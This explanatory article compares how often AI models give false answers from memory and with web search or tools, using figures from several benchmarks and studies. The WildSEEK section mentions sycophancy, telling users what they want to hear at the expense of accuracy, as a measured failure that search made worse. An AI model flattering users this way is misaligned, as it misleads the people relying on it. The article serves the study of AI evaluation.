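# Testing the honesty of AI: the bare model and the deployed system with search and tools

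## What is the difference between testing a model and testing a product?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using billions of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets during training. It can answer a question such as "In what year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" using only its weights. But hardly anyone uses a model on its own. People use products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, in which the company has added written instructions, a search engine, filters and a good deal of ordinary software to the model.

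A tester who wants to know how truthful an AI is can examine the bare model or the deployed system. The bare model is the trained weights answering without search, tools or product safeguards. The deployed system is everything a user meets, including the instructions and the interface. A closed-book test makes the model answer from memory, while a search-enabled test lets it query a search engine or the web first. The results often differ because each added part can correct an error or introduce one, so testers have to measure how much search changes the error rate.

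### One question on its way through a product

The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, a date that is easy to get wrong because work on the bridge began in 1923. In a closed-book test, the model receives a question about the opening date with a line or two of instructions, and a grader compares its answer with 1932. In a product, there are more steps between the question and the answer.

The difference starts with the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and limits. The harness joins the user's question to a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on matters such as tone, when to search and what to refuse. Users rarely see this text, but it can change the model's behaviour a lot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026), a published report on the models' tests, limits and safeguards, describes worse responses than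 before in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with them largely by editing the system prompt of its claude.ai site, without changing the weights.

A product may also route easy questions to a cheap model and sensitive ones to a more guarded model, all under one product name. Often the model itself triggers a search, by writing a request to the search tool instead of an answer. If it answers straight away, the user gets a closed-book answer from a product with search. A model with a poor sense of its own limits will search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience*, the paper behind a widely used closed-book test from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

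If the system searches, the model has to write the query. It relies on its memory to do this, so if it does not recognise an acronym, it will search for the wrong thing. The retriever (the search engine and its index) returns a ranked list of pages, which the harness usually cuts down to passages that fit in the model's input. The page with the right date may be missing or ranked below a page with the wrong one, or the harness may cut the crucial sentence. The generator (the language model that reads the passages and writes the answer) then draws on both the passages and its own memory, which may disagree. The system attaches citations, and a linked page can support all, half or none of the sentence. Filters may also block the exchange or send it to a different model, either before the model receives the question or after it has answered.

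A closed-book test measures what the model remembers and how readily it declines to answer when its memory fails. It leaves out the decision to search, the query, the retrieved pages, the model's reading of them and the citations, and normally the product's own instructions too.

Even a test of the bare model depends partly on how the model is run. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 commercial services, all running models with downloadable weights, with copies that the firm ran itself. Twenty-four of the services scored lower than the firm's own copy by a statistically significant margin. Providers compress weights and cap the length of outputs to save money, and they sometimes introduce bugs. The index tests tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents rather than truthfulness, but the same shortcuts could affect factual answers.

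### Truthful, honest, accurate, calibrated, grounded

People use these words loosely for one another, and the rest of the subject is hard to follow unless they stay apart.

A statement is truthful if it matches the facts, whatever the speaker believes. An honest speaker does not assert what it believes is false and does not try to mislead. Accuracy is the share of a set of questions that the model gets right. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time on the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A statement is grounded if the source that the system cites or was given supports it.

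Suppose the search for the bridge returns a page that mistakenly gives the year construction began as the year the bridge opened. The system answers "The bridge opened in 1923" and links to the page. The answer is fully grounded in that page, but it is false, so it scores zero for accuracy. It also counts against calibration if the system expressed no doubt.

Honesty is harder to judge. If nothing in the model's training pointed to 1932, answering 1923 was an honest mistake. If the same model answers 1932 every time in a closed-book test, it arguably asserted something it had reason to reject, although the passage in front of it may have outweighed its training. One answer doesn't show what a model believes, so a tester needs a second measurement, such as the repeated closed-book answers. The system could have avoided the problem by saying "the linked page gives 1923, but other sources give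 1932", which is true, honest and, with a second link, grounded. Conversely, an answer can be true but ungrounded, as when a system gives 1932 from memory and cites a page that contains no date.

*HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions that tend to draw out false answers. People or programs labeled each response separately for factual errors and for faithfulness errors, which are usually defined as departures from the prompt or the supplied material. GPT-5 made factual errors in 25.15% of responses and faithfulness errors in only 0.73%, so a test of faithfulness alone would have found almost no errors.

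A "hallucination" is a confident statement that is false or unsupported. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes "closed-domain" hallucination, where the model is given a text and departs from it (for instance, by adding information to a summary that was not in the article), from "open-domain" hallucination, where the model has no such source. "Closed-domain" is easily confused with "closed-book", which describes a test that withholds the text. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 beat the company's latest GPT-3.5 model by 29 percentage points at avoiding closed-domain hallucination and by 19 points at avoiding open-domain hallucination.

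### What a hallucination rate divides by

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 test questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines to answer 16. Its hallucination rate depends on how the rate is defined.

| What the 24 wrong answers are a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 24 ÷ 100 | 24% |
| Questions the model attempted | 24 ÷ (60 + 24) | 28.6% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 24 ÷ (24 + 16) | 60% |

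All three figures are correct and useful for different purposes. Someone who asks these questions will get a false answer 24% of the time. When the model does give an answer, it is wrong 28.6% of the time. When it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 60% of the time instead of declining.

These rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a second model gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong, and declines to answer one. Its rate of wrong answers is 9% over all questions and about 9% over attempted ones, both far lower than the first model's. Over the questions it did not get right, its rate is 90%. Someone who saw only that last figure would pick the first model, which gives users more than twice as many wrong answers.

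SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, reports the share of attempted answers that are correct, which here is 60 ÷ 84, or 71.4%. The remaining 28.6% is the figure in the table. SimpleQA also reports an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of that 71.4% and the 60% of all questions that the model got right. Here the F-score is 65.2%.

AA-Omniscience divides by the questions the model did not get right. Its grader sorts answers into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted, and Jackson and colleagues define the rate as

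incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

A partly correct answer is right but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. These answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so the rate can fall when a model does slightly worse. If the grader moved four of the 60 right answers above to partly correct, the rate would fall from 60% to 54.5%. The benchmark also has a net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. The model in the example gets 36. A model that declined every question would get 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models in the original 2025 results.

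Long answers need another method, since a biography or a legal memo is rarely all right or all wrong. Claim-by-claim tests, such as the well-known FActScore (2023), split an answer into short factual claims and check each against a source. The error rate is then a share of claims rather than of answers. If ten answers contain twenty claims each, and one claim in every answer is false, the error rate is 5% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by answer.

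Which model does better can also depend on which errors are counted. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) studied legal question-answering systems that retrieve documents before they answer. It calculated hallucination rates by claim and by answer, along with a stricter version of each that counts only the more severe errors, such as direct contradictions of the evidence. GPT-4 often did slightly better than GPT-5 on the overall rates, but GPT-5 did better on the strict ones.

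### Reading the figures of autumn 2026

The best-known recent hallucination rates come from AA-Omniscience. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

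These are closed-book results. In the 2025 paper, models get no context and no tools, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's current account of its methods, lists the present 3,000-question version as run without tools. The prompt in the 2025 paper tells the model that admitting ignorance, or a need for tools, is better than a wrong answer. A reply such as "I would have to look that up" therefore counts as declining, whereas in a product with search the model might have looked up the answer.

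GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and it works out to roughly a fifth of all questions at most. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page of results for the current version, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 66% accuracy. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra, so Astra must have failed on about a third of the questions at most, and 59% of a third is about a fifth. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting had a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%, which together imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether a search engine is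 available for the questions Carbon declines.

The question set matters too. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dated 30 September, put Argon's rate at 15%. A month later it was 4%. Between the two results, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark, removing saturated and public questions, adding new ones and fixing ambiguous or faulty ones. The revision may explain some of the fall, but GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

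Developers' own figures can differ greatly from independent ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Fortune (2026) found that the company's announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%. The gap does not necessarily mean that anyone miscounted, but readers cannot compare such figures without knowing the questions, the denominator and the tools allowed.

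### One set of weights, several products

So far, "product" has meant a model with things added. Claude Fable 5 shows that a product's name may not even identify which model is answering.

In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to the general public. Both had the same weights, but Fable 5 also had classifiers, programs that sort text by topic, which screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and attempts to copy the model through its outputs. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app notified the user. In the developer API, flagged requests were refused by default with a stated reason, but developers could choose to have Opus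 4.8 answer them.

Anthropic decided case by case whether to test Mythos 5 or Fable 5. It used Mythos 5 to measure the underlying capability and Fable 5 to measure what the public would experience. Outsiders could not do the same because they had no general access to Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what they did instead.

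When Fable 5 refused a task and Opus 4.8 answered instead, Artificial Analysis counted the answer as Fable 5's own. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, and the combined score put Fable 5 first. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one set of results with the fallback answers and another with every refusal marked as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index hardly changed (75.14% with fallback, 74.92% without), but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those on which Opus 4.8 stepped in. Separating the two groups required checking the logs, because the software recorded each switch in a separate log entry. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract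 reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days and the foundation would not hand over its private questions.

Each of these choices is defensible. A company choosing a model for office work will get the blend, so the blended score suits it if its work resembles the test. The same score would badly mislead a biology laboratory. Someone judging the danger if safeguards fail needs to know what the weights can do, and learns little about that from any Fable 5 score in the filtered subjects.

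The hallucination figures have the same problem. On its AA-Omniscience pages, Artificial Analysis labels Fable 5's 65% accuracy "Opus 4.8 Fallback" and the entries for Claude Opus 5.5 "Default Fallback". For these models, the test is closed-book, with no search, but it doesn't seem to be quite a test of the bare model. Anthropic's classifiers still screen questions before they reach the model, and since the benchmark includes health and software engineering, a different model may have answered some of them.

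## How much do error rates change when search and tools are switched on?

The most direct way to measure how search affects error rates is to give one model the same questions twice, first with search off and then with it on. The few studies that have done this found results ranging from an error rate cut in half to no clear change. Much of the variation comes from how hard the questions are to answer from memory and whether a bad citation counts as an error.

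### Short questions with one answer

Search works very well on short factual questions when a web page states the answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4o Search Preview reached 90% on the SimpleQA benchmark and GPT-5 Thinking with web search reached 95.1%. SimpleQA's creators estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty, so a perfect system would score roughly 97%, less than two points above GPT-5 Thinking. For models with search, SimpleQA is now what testers call saturated, meaning it has almost no room left to rank better systems.

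Tests that ask for long answers can also saturate if the topics are well documented. LongFact asks for long answers and checks them claim by claim. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports the GPT-5 family's error rates on LongFact with browsing on and off. Without browsing, the rate can be as low as about 1%, which leaves little room for search to reduce it.

### HalluHard: long answers with citations

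Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard, to stay difficult with search switched on. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the rest had more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published clinical guidelines, and the coding questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

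Each conversation lasts three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, each written by a second language model that plays the user and has read the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims. To save money, the team ran only 100 of the opening questions in each of the legal, research and medical domains, but all 200 in coding, giving 1,500 responses per model.

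In the three domains with citations, a program splits each response into short claims, picks five at random, and checks each one as follows.

1. A language model writes search queries for the claim. Each search returns five candidate sources, and the model can search up to five times, stopping when it judges the evidence sufficient.
2. The program opens the most promising sources in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF at each step.
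3. It cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether the cited work exists and matches the citation, and whether its text supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web for itself.

A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails the check. A true statement with an invented citation therefore counts, and so does a claim that cites a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain.

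Coding answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead checks for installation commands that name nonexistent packages, imports of nonexistent packages or functions, and calls that use nonexistent functions or arguments. Any one of these fails the whole response.

Only two models took the test both ways. Gemini's search returned links that the judge could not open, and the services for the open-weight models had no built-in search. The hallucination rates for the two, in percent, were:

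| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut the average hallucination rate by half for Opus 4.5 and by a little under a third for GPT-5.2 Thinking. This reversed their order, so a buyer who chose GPT-5.2 Thinking for its lower rate without search would get more hallucinations than with Opus 4.5 once both could search. In coding, Opus 4.5 did better without search and GPT-5.2 Thinking did better with it.

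The average mixes two units, because three of its four parts are shares of claims and the coding part is a share of responses. A 60% rate also does not mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false. Without search, the model had to cite legal cases, papers and guidelines from memory, so the test partly measured how well it remembered references.

With search on, the error rate rose in two cells of the table, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on coding. Both changes could easily be chance. If every response is treated as independent, the coding gap, with 600 responses in each condition, is only about 1.3 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference), and the legal gap is about 1.2. Responses from the same conversation aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker still. The safer reading is that search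 had no measurable effect in those two cells, which is still surprising if one expects it to help everywhere.

On legal cases, the reasoning setting changed GPT-5.2's error rate more than search did. Without search, the error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Evaluators who switch on search and change the reasoning setting at the same time could credit search with an improvement that came from reasoning.

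### Real references, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues also separated the two kinds of failure for the research questions. Figures are percentages of claims.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search nearly eliminated invented references for both models, because a search engine returns titles and links that the model only has to copy. It reduced unsupported content much less, and this accounted for almost all of the remaining errors. On research questions, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims had unsupported content, and its total error rate was 29.6%.

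Without search, a user who looks up Opus 4.5's references will find that more than a third are wrong, which is a strong hint not to trust the answer. With search, 93% of the references check out, and a user who checks nothing else will miss nearly all the remaining errors.

The gap between the two models is also almost entirely in content. Fan and colleagues suggest that PDFs are the cause. Many research papers are available mainly in that format, which the models could not open from the links that search returned. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources. If that explanation is right, part of Opus 4.5's lead came from citing pages it could open, and a PDF reader might narrow the gap.

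The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with their joint verdicts 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An error in about one content verdict in eight is too small to explain a fall from 84% to 30%, but it makes a difference of two or three points hard to interpret. The students checked only research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

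In the domains with citations, error rates also rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later ones. The model receives the whole conversation each time, including its own mistakes. Single-question tests cannot detect errors that build up this way. In coding, error rates fell in later turns, apparently because the requests narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function".

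### FACTS: memory and search as separate tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, covers far more models. It reports one score for answering from memory and another for answering with search, but each score uses a separate set of questions, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of search. The scores do show whether the models that remember the most are also the best at looking things up.

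The memory test has 2,104 questions, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as "trivia style". Each reflects something many users have asked about, and its answer is in Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if five open-weight models all got it wrong without search. The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which need several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. All models search with Brave and get the same description of the tool, so no model benefits from its developer's own search index.

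| Model | Memory score (%) | Memory rank | Search score (%) | Search rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1 | 83.8 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 2 | 63.9 | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 3 | 75.3 | 3 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 4 | 74.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 5 | 77.7 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 6 | 64.6 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 7 | 62.4 | 14 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 8 | 65.0 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 9 | 60.0 | 15 |
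| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 10 | 73.2 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 29.0 | 11 | 74.5 | 5 |
| o4 mini | 20.5 | 12 | 66.2 | 10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.4 | 13 | 66.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 14 | 67.9 | 7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 15 | 67.3 | 8 |

The two rankings agree only weakly, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.23 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Gemini 3 Pro leads both lists, and Grok 4 and o3 each hold the same place on both, but the order below them changes a lot. For example, GPT-5 mini scores less than a third as high as GPT-4.1 on the memory test but beats it on the search test.

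Some of the disagreement is noise. Only 5.5 points separate seventh place from fourteenth on search, and each score has a margin of about two points either way. The paper also gives two search scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 74.5% in its main results and 69.8% in its detailed ones, but the difference barely affects the correlation. The choice of questions probably also contributed. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and in one group they also removed those Gemini could answer with ordinary web search. This may have pushed down the Gemini 2.5 models, which do much worse on the search list.

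The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from about 61 points on the memory test to 24 on the search test. A small model with little stored knowledge can still do decently when it can search. Newer results do not change the top of the list much. In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both tests, with 78.93% from memory and 85.56% with search.

These scores count only right answers, and some models decline far more often than others. Claude 4.5 Opus declined 14% of the memory questions and got about 55% wrong, while on the search questions it declined 17% and got about 10% wrong. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the memory questions, so it got only about 16% wrong, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro's 22%. On the search questions it declined 23% and got about 10% wrong. If those patterns carry over to a single set of questions, search would mainly replace Claude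 4.5 Opus's wrong answers and GPT-5 mini's refusals with right answers. Both changes are useful, but a model becomes much less likely to mislead someone only when search replaces its wrong answers.

More searching was not associated with better answers. Grok 4 Fast searched the most of any model, averaging 4.7 searches per question, but scored 16.5 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 3.4.

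The paper contains one true comparison of search on and off. While building the largest group of search questions, 932 two-step questions drawn from Wikipedia, the researchers tested the Gemini models of the time on them. Accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it, a modest gain for questions whose answers are all on the web. To answer a question such as "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?" by searching, a model has to identify the spouse and then find the birthplace, and a mistake at the first step ruins the second. Current models are much better at this kind of two-step search.

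### WildSEEK: the questions people actually ask

Benchmark writers usually pick questions that are hard for models. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) instead started from real conversations with chatbots and labeled 3,077 requests for information by hand. Of these, 1,162 are factoid questions, which a single source could answer, such as whether the lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode. The other 1,915 are analytical and call for comparison, judgment or advice.

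The researchers asked three models the questions, with and without search, and measured how factual their answers to the factoid questions were. Loki, an automatic fact-checker, split each response into claims, searched Google for evidence and scored the response from 0 to 1.

| Model | No search | Search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | +0.049 |
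| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | −0.026 |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues had expected search to help, but conclude that it does not do so consistently. Claude's score fell, and the lack of significance there means little because the researchers used a one-tailed test for improvement, which cannot show whether a fall was more than chance.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small model, and Ceron and colleagues cautiously suggest that small models may gain more from retrieved pages. Better sources do not seem to explain Gemini's improvement. On factoid questions, 63.2% of the informational sites it retrieved had a high credibility rating, the lowest share of the three, while GPT-5.4 had 77.0% and barely improved.

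The study also measured six other kinds of failure, but its text and table conflict. One of the six is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. According to the text, sycophancy was one of the areas where search helped most clearly. In the table, however, the failure rate rises from 9.01% without search to 19.11% with it. The confusion seems to come from a minus sign. The table subtracts the rate with search from the rate without, so the figure for sycophancy, −10.10, means that search made it worse. The average across all six kinds of failure also rises, from 8.84% to 10.75%, yet the table lists that change as +1.91, the sign for an improvement. These figures cannot support a claim in either direction until the researchers correct the text or the table, but the factuality scores do not have this problem.

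### Why the results disagree

HalluHard suggests that search can halve the error rate, while WildSEEK suggests that search hardly changes it. Some of this gap arises because they tested different models, but their tests also differ in ways that would produce a gap even with the same model.

Models make fewer errors on ordinary questions, so search can remove fewer. If we read Loki's score as the share of claims that held up, GPT-5.4 was wrong on only 11% of claims without search, so even a perfect search tool could have gained at most 11 points. On HalluHard, Opus 4.5 started with an error rate of 60%. Comparing proportions instead of points narrows the gap with HalluHard for one model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share of unsupported claims fell from 13.3% to 8.4%, a cut of more than a third and proportionally larger than GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement on HalluHard. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet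 4.6 show no real benefit on either measure.

Models most need help with rare facts. In a side experiment without search, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about things they had made up and others about obscure but real ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined to answer about the made-up items and did worse on the obscure real ones. The researchers attribute this to the training data, where an obscure painting leaves a few traces, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. The HalluHard benchmark's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, describes models filling the gaps with "most likely" details. Search can supply the missing details, but few everyday questions are about things this obscure.

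The definition of an error matters at least as much. Suppose a model without search correctly states what a medical guideline recommends but gets the guideline's title wrong. HalluHard counts this as a hallucination, while Loki, which looks for any evidence that the statement is true, would probably pass it. If the model finds the right title once search is on, HalluHard records an improvement and WildSEEK would probably record none, although the user received the same correct advice both times. HalluHard's result is more useful for a lawyer who has to file the citation, and WildSEEK's for someone who won't open it.

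The length of the answer matters too. A short answer makes one claim that could be wrong, and search either finds the fact or doesn't. When the model writes a long answer, it can use what it finds to add more claims, each of which may be false. Fan and colleagues' results for reasoning effort, again without search, illustrate this. At low effort, Opus 4.5 produced 1,184 claims for checking on legal cases, and 46.2% of them failed. At high effort it produced 1,454, and 44.8% failed. The rate fell slightly, but the number of failed claims rose from about 547 to about 651. A test that reported only the rate would show a small improvement even though the reader had more false statements to deal with.

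The fact-checker's errors also limit the scores. If it wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, a flawless system scores 0.90 with or without search. At scores of 0.85 to 0.92, such errors could hide a real gain from search. They could also create a false gain, because a model that searches Google may repeat the same pages that Loki then finds on Google, even if those pages are wrong.

A model with search switched on can still answer from memory. FACTS uses questions that are hard to answer without searching, and HalluHard requires citations, which strongly encourages searching. An everyday question about high-protein foods encourages it much less. If the model rarely searches, testing it with search on is nearly the same as testing it with search off.

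### Tools other than search

Products also let models open documents, run code and operate other software. There is less evidence on how these tools affect truthfulness than on how search does, and some of it is indirect.

The best evidence that reading full documents helps comes from programs that check AI answers. Fan and colleagues compared three of these checkers with two human annotators. The oldest, SAFE, reads only the short snippets that a search engine displays, while HalluHard's judge opens the full page or PDF. On whether a reference was real, SAFE agreed with the humans 94.0% of the time and HalluHard's judge 97.0%. On whether the source supported the claim, SAFE agreed 81.8% of the time, an OpenAI model with its own web search 84.9%, and HalluHard's judge 87.9%. The pattern makes sense, because a snippet is enough to show that a paper exists but often too short to show what it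 found. However, the six-point gap on whether sources supported claims amounts to only about seven verdicts out of roughly 120. HalluHard's judge could also choose how many searches to make, so opening documents may not explain the whole difference.

Code is easier to check than prose. The coding errors in HalluHard are references to packages and functions that don't exist, and most would stop a program with an error message the first time it ran. A model that can run its own code should therefore catch many of them before the user sees the answer. Fan and colleagues switched on only web search, so their results don show how many errors running code would catch. Web search halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate and had no measurable effect on Opus 4.5's. Running code can confirm that a function exists or that a sum is right, but not that a date in a biography is correct, and a program that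 runs without errors may still compute the wrong thing.

Tools also introduce errors that cannot happen in a closed-book test. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of these mistakes in records of AI agents at work: a plan based on an invented premise, a tool call with made-up or misplaced inputs, and a misreading of what a tool returned. They then asked 14 models whether each record contained a mistake. The best accuracy was 72.36% in English and 64.55% in Chinese, on a scale where always answering "uncertain" would score 50%. The results show that another model asked to check an agent's work would miss many of these mistakes, but because the errors were planted, the study does not measure how often agents make them in normal use.

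The same study tested whether models can find false statements planted in ordinary text, such as a changed date or an action attributed to the wrong person. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at around 84%, and most other models scored between 50% and 70%. Web search helped only partly, even though each false statement contradicted a source such as a Wikipedia passage.

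## Why do wrong answers survive a search?

A model with a search engine can still get a question wrong because it doesn't search, searches for the wrong thing, finds a bad page or misreads a good one. It may also be too confident in its answer after searching. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, followed four models through these steps. The figures below come from the revised version, which uses experiments run in August 2026.

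### Old facts and recent facts

Kale used two sets of questions. The first has 783 questions about fixed facts that predate the end of the models' training data, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Each model answered these once without search and once with its developer's built-in search tool. The second set has 288 questions whose answers changed after the training data ended, such as who runs a certain company now. The models answered these only with search on, because from memory they could only give outdated answers.

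With search on, a model could search at most twice, and nothing in the prompt encouraged it to search at all. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer or a listed variant of it. The accuracy figures, in percent, were:

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search | Recent facts, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 |
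| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 |

Search helped every model on the older facts, and helped the two weaker ones most. On the recent facts, even GPT-5 got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, though Kale chose questions that a single well-aimed search should answer from the first one or two results.

### Searches that never happen

The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the recent questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. GPT-5-mini skipped the search on 36 questions, about two-fifths of its 91 wrong answers. Haiku 4.5 skipped it on 26, a little under a quarter of its errors. When a model has learned the name of a former chief executive in training, it has no obvious sign that the name is out of date, even if the question contains a word such as "currently".

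On the older facts, Haiku skipped the search on 102 of the 783 questions. Kale's figures imply that its closed-book accuracy was about 79% on those questions and 36% on the rest. Haiku was therefore fairly good at choosing when to skip the search, but 22 of the 102 answers were still wrong.

Kale also found that accuracy fell as the number of searches rose, and took this as a sign that unnecessary searches can do harm. On the older facts, Haiku was right 78.6% of the time with no search, 77.7% with one and 35.1% with two. But models search more when a question is hard, so the difficulty of the questions may explain the drop.

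### When a search breaks a right answer

Kale's paired answers to the older questions are a better test of harm. Haiku searched on 681 of them, with these results:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 |

Search turned 295 wrong answers into right ones and 33 right answers into wrong ones. With search on, Haiku made 198 errors. Of these, 143 were errors that search had failed to fix, and 22 were on questions it never searched.

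The same table yields a rule for when searching is worthwhile. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model would get right without searching, *f* the share of its wrong answers that a search fixes, and *h* the share of its right answers that a search breaks. Over many questions, searching adds *f*(1 − *a*) right answers per question and removes *ha*. It therefore raises accuracy when

*f*(1 − *a*) > *ha*, which is the same as *a* < *f* ÷ (*f* + *h*).

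For Haiku, *f* is 295 ÷ 438, or 0.67, and *h* is 33 ÷ 243, or 0.14, so the break-even point is *a* = 0.83. Before searching, Haiku's accuracy on the questions it searched was 36%, far below that point, and searching raised it by 38 points. If the same rates had applied to the 102 questions it didn't search, searching them would have added only about three right answers. On a set of questions that Haiku already got 95% right, searching every time would lower its accuracy by nine or ten points, because there would be few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break.

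Haiku's 0.83 is specific to Haiku, because *f* and *h* also change with the model. A stronger model may write better queries and be harder to mislead with a bad page, which would raise *f* and lower *h*. But its remaining errors are probably on harder questions, which would lower *f*. If GPT-5 had searched every older question at Haiku's rates, its accuracy would have risen from 75.5% to about 82%. It reached 90.7%, so it must have fixed more errors, broken fewer right answers or chosen better when to search.

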